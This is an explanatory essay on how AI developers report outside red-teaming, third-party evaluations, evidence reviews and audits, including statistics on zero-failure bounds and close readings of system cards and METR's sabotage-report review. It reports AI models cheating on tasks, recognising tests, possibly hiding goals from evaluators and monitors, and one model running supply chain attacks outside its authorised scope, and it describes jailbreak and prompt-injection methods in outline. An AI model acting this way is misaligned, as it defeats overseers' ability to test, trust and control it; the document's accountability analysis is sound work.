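# How AI developers disclose outside red-teaming, consultation and audits in their safety reports

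## Safety reports and the outside contributions they describe

When a company releases a new AI model, it often publishes a safety report, which describes what the model can do, what harm it might cause and which tests the company ran. The report is usually written by the model's developer, the company that trained and released it. Many safety reports mention outside people and organisations, such as specialists who attacked the model before release, institutes that measured its abilities and physicians who gave advice. An assessor is an outside person or organisation that tests, reviews or audits a developer's models or practices. Outside input includes both assessors' work and outside advice.

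### The documents

The oldest of these documents is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. They had narrow systems in mind, and their worked examples covered a detector of smiles in photographs and a classifier of toxic comments. Each card centered on a breakdown of errors by group. When the smile detector classified an older man as smiling, it was wrong far more often than for other people. The intended readers ranged from engineers choosing a model to policymakers and the people whom a model affects. Outside review had only a minor place in the card, where a developer could mention "review by an external board, or testing with a specific community" under "ethical considerations".

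A system card describes a whole AI product, such as a chat assistant. It covers the filters, tools and standing instructions around the trained model as well as the model itself, because a change in any of them can change what a user gets. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on system cards, credits Meta with formalising the idea. Developers now use "model card" and "system card" loosely, and "system card" mostly means the report released with a new model for customers, researchers and journalists. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that these reports can give few details of how the developer reached its results. OpenAI summarises outsiders' pre-release tests in its system cards.

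In a risk report, the developer argues for a conclusion about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks, has a chapter on these reports, with sections on timing, redaction and external review. A risk report can cover one model or several, so its date need not match a launch, and it suits readers who want to check the reasoning. Assessors can also write risk reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the participating companies rather than any single release for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and it intends to repeat the exercise periodically.

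"Transparency report" is the least precise of the names. A developer writes one to answer questions set by an outside body, for that body and the public to read. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, for example, summarizes the outside testing of one model, GPT-4o, as involving more than 100 people, 45 languages and 29 countries. Some laws also use the name for documents they require.

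### Why the developer's word falls short

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al.) acknowledges that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in. The paper says the format is unlikely to be standardised enough in the near term to prevent misleading results, deliberate or not, and suggests using third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside the card.

Readers of today's safety reports face the same problem, with higher stakes. The developer chose the tests, ran them, decided which results were acceptable, and has a product to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman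 Chowdhury, who then led the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

A developer can miss problems in its own model without acting in bad faith. People who have worked on a model for months share assumptions about it, and a virologist or a penetration tester knows things that the developer's staff do not. OpenAI gives much the same reasons for inviting outsiders, including guarding against confirmation bias.

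Outsiders have a weakness of their own, though. The developer has access and lacks credibility; the outsider may have credibility and often lacks access. Getting access means staying on good terms with the company. METR takes no payment from developers, but according to NPR it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its subsidised use of AI products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". (Several authors of *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI systems, so some discount on their enthusiasm for auditing seems fair. The conflict of interest they describe is real either way.)

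### Five kinds of outside input

Readers can judge an outsider's contribution better by what the person did and what conclusion the developer wanted from them than by the person's job title or payment.

In external red-teaming, people outside the developer search for ways to make the model or its safeguards fail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes them as using techniques that malicious actors might employ. They report the failures they find but are not asked to judge how dangerous the model is overall. A list of failures would not be enough to judge that, because ten failures may come from ten attempts or from ten thousand.

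In a third-party evaluation, an outside assessor measures a model with a test it defines and runs itself, then interprets the result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. Using its results and scores that OpenAI shared, METR concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework. Once a model is public, an assessor can evaluate it without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models done with no company involvement. A developer has no obvious reason to mention such evaluations in its own report.

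In an evidence review, an outsider mostly reads the developer's methods, data and reasoning to judge whether they support its conclusion. OpenAI used this form for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It had deliberately trained the model toward dangerous abilities to estimate the worst case. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that training, so OpenAI had them criticize the method instead. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this process, which took several weeks. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted version of the report and judged, among other things, whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. Unlike an evaluator, who reports on the model, a reviewer reports on the developer's argument. Replication, in which an outsider re-runs the developer's own tests, falls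 somewhere between evaluation and review.

An audit uses non-public information to check a developer's claims or practices against criteria stated in advance. If a developer claims to monitor all internal use of a model, a reviewer might find the claim well argued on the documents supplied, whereas an auditor would ask for the logs. The distinction is blurry in practice. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense does not yet exist, but they count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR calls that work a review, and "evidence review" seems a better name than "audit" because METR judged how well Anthropic had argued its case.

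In consultation, the developer asks experts, affected groups or the public for advice on what a model should do or what a good answer looks like, and then decides for itself. OpenAI's network of physicians and its council on well-being are examples. Their members do not have to judge whether a model is safe.

Developers' own labels do not exactly match these five categories, and they change over time. In 2024, according to Stanford HAI, an OpenAI manager divided the company's outside work into red-teaming, specialist assessments and independent research. A year later, OpenAI listed independent evaluations, methodology reviews and "expert probing" as its third-party assessments and put red-teaming in a separate category.

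### Four hard cases

*A paid contractor under a confidentiality agreement* can make any of the five kinds of contribution. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, has them sign non-disclosure agreements and approves their publications in advance. It says that no payment depends on the result. METR took no money for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also signed an agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and it warned readers not to treat the result as robust formal oversight. Payment and confidentiality affect how far a reader should trust a finding, but they don't change the kind of contribution. A contractor who runs the developer's tests to the developer's plan because the company is short of staff is harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum counts such extra capacity as a legitimate use of third parties, under the heading "supplementation", but a developer that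 presented this work as independent testing would be overstating it.

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test AI models before release. Readers could easily mistake their involvement for official approval. Their work is third-party evaluation when they measure capabilities and red-teaming when they attack safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions work with them on both capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse, and says it led to concrete improvements. This testing would be an audit only if it checked a stated claim or standard, which government involvement alone does not provide.

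How to classify a clinician's rating of a model's answers depends on who draws the conclusion. If a doctor marks answers on the developer's form and the developer works out what the marks mean, that is consultation. If she writes the cases, sets the pass mark and reports the result, she has run a third-party evaluation. If she poses as a patient and tries to coax out harmful advice, she is red-teaming. OpenAI's expert probing is near the border between consultation and third-party evaluation. Biology specialists tried their own scenarios on a model that refuses nothing, then scored how much it would help a novice. OpenAI classifies this as third-party assessment, but consultation looks like the closer fit because the experts supplied scores that the company used in its own assessment.

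A *public bug bounty* pays people for flaws they report. It is a form of external red-teaming, with limits on what counts. OpenAI excludes tricks that only make a model use rude language or repeat what any search engine would find. Bounties lack coverage because nobody assigns participants an area to search. Nobody has to draw an overall conclusion from the reports either, and a month with few reports could mean that the model is robust or that the reward is too small.

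### How a finding becomes a sentence

Information from an outside assessment can be lost at five points before publication: the choice of assessor, the assessor's access, the assessor's report, the developer's summary, and redaction. For example, a developer might hire a security firm to find out whether its unreleased model will help someone break into a company's network.

A developer's choice of assessor can leave failures undiscovered. If it hires a firm that works in English and never calls a rival that specialises in attacks in other languages, it may miss serious failures in those languages, and no document will record the gap. OpenAI lists selecting the testers among the main steps of its red-teaming campaigns, along with defining the scope, deciding which models the testers see and settling the format of their final reports. Anthropic gave up some control over one such choice in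 April 2026, when it began letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, as the blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The firm's *access* is limited to four working days with an older version of the model than the one the public will use. Real assessments can be this short. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model but got four, NPR found. A standard that several assessors have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. Readers cannot tell from an assessment's results which questions the assessor had no time to ask.

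The firm's tester finds that the model refuses a plain request for an attack, but when she splits the job into small, harmless-looking steps, she gets a working attack in 12 of 40 attempts. She also notes that her success rate was still climbing on the last day.

The *assessor's report* includes the figure of 12 of 40. It omits the climbing rate because she doesn't have enough data to support it. Even careful assessors have to make choices like this, and they can matter a great deal. METR tried to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes in half its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. A reader who saw only the first would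 not have known how much the estimate depended on the rule for scoring cheating.

Next, the developer writes its *summary* for the system card: "An external security firm found that splitting a request into smaller steps defeated the model's safeguards in some attempts. We have since strengthened them." The summary replaces "twelve in forty" with "some" and leaves out the four days, the older version and the firm's name. Such omissions are common. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys developers on safety, that it covers assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit methods and sometimes do not name the assessors. Checklists such as the audit card are meant to prevent these omissions.

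The last step is *redaction*. A colleague at the developer worries that the sentence teaches attackers the method. The worry is reasonable, and such cuts can be defensible. METR (2025), which saw both versions of an Anthropic risk report, found the redactions justified on balance. In the invented case, no outsider compares the versions. The published sentence reads, "External testing identified some weaknesses in the model's cyber safeguards, which we have since addressed." This is true, but a reader cannot tell from it that the attack took little more than patience, that it worked three times in ten, or that nobody outside the company has tried it on the repaired model.

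## External red-teaming: what is done and what gets reported

The public saw only one vague sentence about the hypothetical security firm's finding. To decide how much weight to give such a sentence, readers need to know how the red-teaming was done. Most of the useful facts are routine details, such as how many hours the testers had and which version of the model they attacked.

### From recruitment to retest

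A red-teaming exercise starts with recruitment. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six exercises and identifies three kinds of team: handpicked experts, members of the public (crowdworkers or visitors to a live event), and language models that carry out the attacks. The choice of team affects the findings. Crowdworkers with little time focused on harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Experts explored other risks in more detail. A developer can report how many testers it recruited, what they specialise in, how it picked them and what it paid them. The number of testers alone gives little indication of the team's expertise, since a team of fifty could include only one virologist.

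The developer then briefs the testers on what to look for. Precise instructions steer testers toward problems the developer already expects. Developers hope that loose instructions will produce more varied testing, but some testers who were short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit. A developer can publish its instructions or, if those are sensitive, a list of the risks it asked people to test. Feffer and colleagues also want developers to name the significant risks that testers knowingly skipped, which is less appealing to publish.

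Outside testers may get a version of the model with all, some or none of its safeguards running. Attacking a model without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who got past them, while attacking the finished product shows whether someone could get past them. Microsoft's red team, which describes its work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), tries to imitate real attacks on whole systems. That team is in-house, but the same distinction applies to outside testers. Developers should report which version was tested, how it differs from the one customers get, and which safeguards were on.

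The time testers spend varies widely. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, crowdworkers spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and visitors to a live event got one task each. Two other exercises went on for six or seven months before release. The length of an exercise is a poor measure of effort, because an expert with access for six months may have used it for only two afternoons. Reports would be more informative if they gave person-hours, the number of attempts, and any automated tools and computing power used. Readers could then judge whether a real attacker would have kept trying for longer.

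When an attack works, the tester records what she asked, what the model answered and how bad the answer was. She has less reason to record unsuccessful attacks, but nobody can calculate the model's failure rate without them. Severity ratings also depend on who assigns them, and one person could count two serious failures in a log where another counts twenty. The developer can publish the number of attempts and failures for each type of harm, the severity scale and the name of whoever applied it without revealing how any attack works.

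The developer then decides what to fix. It might retrain the model, add a filter, restrict access or leave things as they are. All six exercises found harmful or risky behavior, but none led the developer to hold the model back. An exercise that stopped a release might never appear in public documents, so these cases cannot show how often red-teaming stops a release. The lack of detail about fixes is a stronger basis for criticism than the lack of halted releases. Feffer and colleagues often found it hard to tell whether a developer had dealt with a problem sufficiently.

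A *retest* can help show whether a fix worked. Repeating the old attacks on the repaired model shows only whether those attacks still work. Testers also need to try new variations, because a filter can block one phrasing and miss another. The developer can report whether anyone retested the model, whether outsiders did it, and whether they tested the version that customers received.

### GPT-4 and OpenAI's account of its method

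OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023 at the back of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, is an early example of how developers report this work. The report lists "adversarial testing with domain experts" among the steps OpenAI took to reduce harm. In the card, OpenAI said it had engaged more than 50 experts to help it understand the model and the risks of releasing it.

OpenAI was fairly open about which versions of GPT-4 it examined. It concentrated on two and explained that it left out the base model, which had not yet been trained to be a usable assistant, because the experts had struggled to get it to show the behavior they were looking for. But OpenAI also tested several similar versions before the launch version of 10 March and drew on that work in its analysis, so a reader may find it hard to match a finding to the model that the public got.

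Organisers published examples of harmful answers for only half of the six exercises, including OpenAI's. OpenAI did not release the full set of attacks, and Feffer and colleagues found no cost figures for any of the expert teams. The company reported the number of experts, a set of risk areas, selected examples and a description of the fixes. These details show that the experts found real problems, but it is much less clear how hard they had to work to find them.

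The card also listed the Alignment Research Center's work under "expert red teaming." OpenAI gave the non-profit early access so that it could assess the risk of power-seeking behavior. Assessing one defined risk is closer to a third-party evaluation than to red teaming.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) helps explain OpenAI's broad use of the term. OpenAI describes external red-teaming as collaborating with domain experts to evaluate the capabilities and risks of models and systems. Under that description, an expert could take part without attacking anything. OpenAI does distinguish a model from the system built around it, which helps clarify what the testers were testing. It also distinguishes outside testers from staff, and manual work from automated work.

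OpenAI's paper is a guide to the red-teaming process, and OpenAI suggests that other organisations could apply the same principles. Under this process, the developer makes the main decisions, starting with the choice of testers. A general method also cannot replace figures for a particular release, because a developer could follow it faithfully whether it tested for two weeks or six months before launch.

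### What Feffer and colleagues found missing

After a US presidential order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times, Feffer and colleagues asked whether the term was precise enough to build regulation on. They gathered public material on six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and a public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference. They warned that the six were not a representative sample. Not all of the work was external, since DeepMind used language models to attack Gopher.

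The organisers differed widely in what they disclosed. For Claude 1, Anthropic released a dataset of 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers. OpenAI and DeepMind published examples. The organisers of the other three exercises published no specific examples. For Claude 2, experts examined national-security risks, and Anthropic judged the findings too sensitive to publish but was piloting a process for sharing them with the people who needed to know.

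Secrecy of that kind has an obvious justification, but much of the missing information, such as hours worked and budgets, seems unlikely to help an attacker. None of the organisers gave the full cost of an exercise. They usually disclosed what crowdworkers earned, but not what experts or automated attacks cost. Without these figures, an outside group can't tell whether it could afford to do the same work.

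Feffer and colleagues turned their criticisms into a bank of questions to guide people who run red-teaming exercises. Most of the questions also work as checklist items for what a report should state.

| Stage | What Feffer and colleagues ask |
|---|---|
| Before | Which version of the model will the team attack, and with which safeguards? What risk is the exercise about, and why that one? What would count as success, and could someone else reproduce the exercise? Who is on the team, how many are outsiders, and what incentives do they have? |
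| During | Is there a time limit? How much computing power do the testers have, and is it realistic for an attacker? What instructions, access and tools do they get? |
| After | Who can read the findings, and why does the developer withhold any details? How much time, money, computing power and expertise did the exercise use? What will the developer fix, who is responsible, and how will anyone know that the fix works? |

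They also reviewed 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone would call a failure, such as leaking private data. So if a developer says only that it "red-teamed" a model, readers can't tell even what kind of harm the testers looked for.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". They were mostly criticizing the claims companies and policymakers make about the practice. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they wanted developers to keep doing it alongside other tests. They relied on public documents, so a developer could have run a thorough exercise but described it badly.

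*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a different criticism, that these exercises focus too narrowly on technical vulnerabilities in models and neglect the broader critical thinking that red-teaming meant in the military and in cybersecurity. If that is right, better reporting would not be enough, because even a complete record of every attempt and every hour would describe a search that was too narrow.

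### What has changed since 2024

Some safety reports now devote much more space to outside attacks. A card that Anthropic published in June 2026 has a section headed "External Red Teaming" in its chapter on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Other sections cover attackers who adapt to the model's defenses and a live bug bounty. All these sections concern prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

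Safety reports have also begun to give the number of attack attempts. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes campaigns of 200 attempts each by an adaptive attacker. Feffer and colleagues had asked for this kind of figure on effort. The card is 153 pages long, compared with 55 for GPT-5's, though length is a poor measure of disclosure.

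Developers still report how many outsiders they consulted. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) mentioned feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. This is almost four times the number of experts it reported for GPT-4, but the partners gave feedback on real uses of the model, which is different from trying to break its safeguards. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi quotes the card's passage on a bug bounty open to selected researchers. He found the card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's recent ones.

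### Claude Opus 5.5, sentence by sentence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, opens with an executive summary, which is all many readers will read. Several of the summary's sentences concern outside tests or resistance to attack and deserve close reading.

Anthropic determined that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing its researchers and engineers, and that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. It adds that "[e]xternal testing produced findings consistent with this determination," but does not say in that sentence who did the testing or how long they had. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and the firm Frontier Design among the external evaluators. The summary of a card that Anthropic published three weeks earlier also named METR.

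METR (2026) measured how well the model performs on AI research tasks. This is a third-party evaluation, though a hurried reader could take "external testing" to mean that outsiders attacked the model. METR also stated that it did not intend to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so "consistent with" is about the strongest wording its work could support.

Anthropic next says that the rules on misuse for hacking are the same as for Claude Opus 5, and that it considers the safeguards "comparably robust" to those on Claude Fable 5.1. Readers can judge how strong the safeguards are in absolute terms only from what Anthropic published about Fable 5.1. Anthropic doesn't say here whether outsiders or staff tested the robustness, or how large a difference still counts as comparable.

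Anthropic reports a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while it works on false alarms from its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for misuse. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Presumably the classifiers now block more harmless requests than Anthropic would like, and it plans to narrow the margin later. This disclosure is helpful because a result obtained with the wide margin may not hold after the change. It is unclear from this sentence which setting the testers faced, or whether anyone will repeat the attacks after Anthropic narrows the margin.

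The sentence most likely to reassure people is "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." It implies that Anthropic grades jailbreaks by severity and knows of none graded critical, but it doesn't rule out less severe ones. "We" could mean only Anthropic's staff or also include reports from outsiders, and the sentence doesn't state how many attempts were made, how many hours were spent or when the search ended. Anthropic used the same wording in the summary of its 1 September card, so readers of the two summaries can't tell from that sentence whether the second search was longer or shorter than the first.

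On prompt injection, Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 performed "similarly or better than Claude Opus 5" on every evaluation in the card. This comparison doesn't include a failure rate and covers only the evaluations Anthropic chose to report. The sentence also doesn't specify whether outsiders ran any of them. Anthropic immediately adds the qualification that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow certain malicious instructions. In the launch announcement, Anthropic says simply that the model is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

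The executive summary's sentence about critical jailbreaks could include one more clause saying how many people tried to find them and how many attempts they made. Readers could then judge how much weight to give the fact that none were found. The results table and full details of attempts and hours belong in the body of the card.

### What zero failures can mean

Suppose testers make n attempts to defeat a model's safeguards and none succeeds. If each attempt independently has probability p of succeeding, the chance that all n are unsuccessful is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p above which this chance is less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

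If testers find no failures in 60 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%, and if they find none in 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1%. If people made 100,000 similar attempts after release, those rates would mean 5,000 and 100 successful attacks, respectively. A developer could truthfully write "we found no failures" in either case, or even after two attempts, when the true rate could be as high as 78%. Readers can't calculate this upper limit without knowing the number of attempts.

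Attempts are rarely independent, so even a published n can make the safeguards look stronger than they are. If the 3,000 attempts came from 30 testers who each tried 100 variations of one idea, and the variations of each idea all worked or all failed together, the testers would really have tried only 30 things. The bound would then rise from 0.1% to about 10%. The truth is usually somewhere between. Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per tester and ρ measures how alike one tester's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 attempts count as about 144 independent ones, and the bound is about 2%. Testers who saw no failures can't estimate ρ from their own results, because every result is the same.

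Attackers also learn from earlier attempts, so their chance of success can rise during a campaign, as it did for the invented security firm. For adaptive attacks, counting campaigns therefore makes more sense than counting attempts. Suppose outsiders run 40 campaigns of 200 attempts each and none succeeds. Treating all 8,000 attempts as independent gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 0.04% per attempt. If each campaign is treated as one trial, the chance that a similar campaign would succeed could be as high as 7%, which is the more relevant figure for anyone worried about a patient attacker. Readers can calculate either figure if the developer reports the number of both campaigns and attempts.

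The model may also change during testing. If a developer adds up attempts on four successive versions, n is larger than the number of attempts on any one of them, and the released version may have faced only the last few dozen. Testers also try the attacks they know, in the areas they were hired to cover and the time they have, so their attempts are not a random sample of what people will try after release. The bound applies only to attacks like theirs, so a report needs the list of untested risks that Feffer and colleagues want as well as the count.

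## Third-party evaluations, evidence reviews and audits

Third-party evaluators, evidence reviewers and auditors draw their own conclusions, which the developer can then quote, whereas red-teamers report failures and leave others to interpret them. The weight a reader should give an assessor's conclusion depends on what the assessor saw first-hand and what it accepted on the developer's word.

### What each assessor takes on trust

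Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't do a junior researcher's job, and its evidence is a survey of its own staff.

Of the three kinds of outside assessor, an evidence reviewer has to trust the developer most. She reads the survey, asks how the developer chose the respondents and judges whether their answers support the claim. She has to assume that the answers are complete and that the developer didn't run a second survey and leave it out. If she publishes a favorable conclusion, readers can believe that the developer's argument holds as long as its facts are true.

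Third-party evaluators give the model research tasks instead of using the survey. They see the results themselves, but they rely on the developer to supply the right version of the model and describe it honestly. If the model is already on public sale, they have to take almost nothing on trust. Readers can believe the results for the version tested, on the tasks and under the conditions used. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better-prepared evaluator might have gotten better results.

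In principle, an auditor takes the least on trust. She could interview the staff who answered the survey and check logs of the model's work inside the company. Readers can then believe, with the confidence she states, that the claim was true when she checked it.

This order assumes that all three assessors are answering the same broad question. An evaluator with a narrow question and their own data may need less trust than an auditor who has to judge a whole company from the company's records.

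### How developers classify outside assessments

OpenAI divides its third-party assessments differently. Its "independent evaluations" are ordinary third-party evaluations. For GPT-5, they covered subjects including long stretches of autonomous work, deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory biology. OpenAI gave the evaluators early versions of the model and some of its own results. The hacking and biology evaluators could test the model with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning may be the only evidence that a model is doing badly on purpose.

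OpenAI's methodology reviews are evidence reviews. After the review of gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded in its paper and system card which recommendations it had adopted, and it gave reasons for rejecting the others. Other developers could copy this at little cost. Readers can see where the reviewers and the company disagreed, which they could never learn from a sentence saying that outside experts had reviewed the method. (The remaining category, expert probing, is closer to consultation.)

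The Frontier Model Forum classifies third-party assessments by what the developer wants from them. For *confirmation*, the assessor checks the developer's work by re-running its tests, examining its methods or following its whole argument from results to conclusion. For *robustness*, the assessor uses methods the developer did not, including attacks on the safeguards. For *supplementation*, the assessor provides skills or staff the developer lacks.

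The Forum acknowledges that confirmation has limits. Re-running tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and a model can give different answers on a second run. A reviewer who examines only the method won't notice mistakes in carrying it out. Even a reviewer who follows the whole argument works from documents, which describe how safeguards should operate, not necessarily how they do.

The Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal safety work, and points out that internal teams know their systems better than outsiders do. This is hard to dispute, and a company would be reckless to stop testing its models because METR tests them. But the Forum, whose members are developers, would also let developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deep the work should go. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any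 dangerous threshold. But developers often estimate that distance themselves, and an outsider might reasonably want to check the estimate first.

Neither classification includes audits. The Forum excludes them from the scope of its report. OpenAI's three categories all concern models and tests, and none covers whether the company follows its own safety rules.

### METR's review of a sabotage risk report

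In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed no significant risk of sabotage. It used "sabotage" to mean actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic examined eight routes to catastrophe, such as the model hiding flaws in code to help a later model or distorting decisions inside a government, and gave four general reasons to think all eight unlikely.

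Bowman, Wagner and colleagues had made a similar case about earlier models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic released the report together with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

A small team at METR received the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February, including five passages that Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal review. Over the next three weeks, METR asked Anthropic's staff more than two dozen questions, some of which led to several rounds of messages. METR had separately measured how well Opus 4.6 does on software tasks, so it did not rely entirely on information from Anthropic.

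Anthropic cited intellectual property for four of the redactions and public safety for the fifth. METR noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, only commercially sensitive information. METR thought that publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm and tell the public little more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

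METR judged each claim on how good the reasoning was, whether the information was adequate, and whether METR itself believed the claim. It did this twice because Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of METR's review.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view, February version | METR's view, March version | Reasoning, March version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible" | Agree | Agree | Significant issues |
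| The risk is also low for similar models covered by the report | Mostly agree | Mostly agree | Significant issues |
| Current training is unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Agree | Sufficient |
| Anthropic's tests of the model's goals found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Agree | Sufficient |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Uncertain | Uncertain | Significant issues |
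| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree | Agree | Significant issues |

The "uncertain" entry affects more than its own row. If the model could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, it is much less reassuring that the tests found none. For this reason, METR gave lower ratings to the reasoning on three of the eight routes to catastrophe.

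**Where it disagreed.** METR had two main objections. One concerned evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises a test as a test. METR expected that Opus 4.6 could tell that many of Anthropic's scenarios were artificial, so good behavior in them showed little unless Anthropic also studied how awareness changed behavior. METR also knew of some minor bad behavior that Anthropic's tests had missed. While measuring the model's abilities, for instance, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for the previous model. (It had used different set-ups and detection methods for the two, so the comparison is rough.)

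The other objection was about the evidence that Opus 4.6 lacked the skills for serious sabotage. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff members thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally said that this was likely, and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them, and it asked for a more rigorous way to rule out dangerous abilities.

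The review also describes two problems that Anthropic left out of its report. Anthropic told METR privately that its tests of whether the model can slip hidden side tasks past a monitor had methodological problems, and that the model probably did worse on them than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also said that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that staff then gave those tasks a basic check by hand.

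Anthropic published its report without the five passages. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions and advised readers to use the review of the February version, the one METR first received. METR had dropped nine objections after the revision, two of them significant. It expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the March version, though perhaps not in the same words. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, and METR reworded one minor objection at Anthropic's request.

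METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible reasoning about the risk, but nobody had this evidence on the day of release, so METR's agreement doesn't fully support Anthropic's decision to release the model.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. It would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. METR also criticized Anthropic for counting a missing survey answer as a "no". It withdrew that complaint in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which allows for corrections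 METR expected Anthropic to make.

In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic devoted one sentence to METR's testing, describing it as "consistent with this conclusion". Anthropic could also truthfully have told its customers that METR agreed with its conclusion. A reader couldn't tell from either wording whether METR found Anthropic's case convincing, or found it weak and reached the same conclusion for better reasons of its own.

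### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a system card on 3 September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model before release, and on 28 September it published its own post on the results. They concerned supply chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches victims by tampering with software they rely on. Nobody had asked Astra to attack the software, which was outside the scope of the exercise. The tests ran in a simulation, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off.

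According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and 0% for the older GPT-5.5.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with OpenAI's list of the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety. One is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI's own tests support this, and most of them involve the same kind of overstepping that AISI looked for.

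| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked off-limits services planted near very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or barrier in office tasks | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
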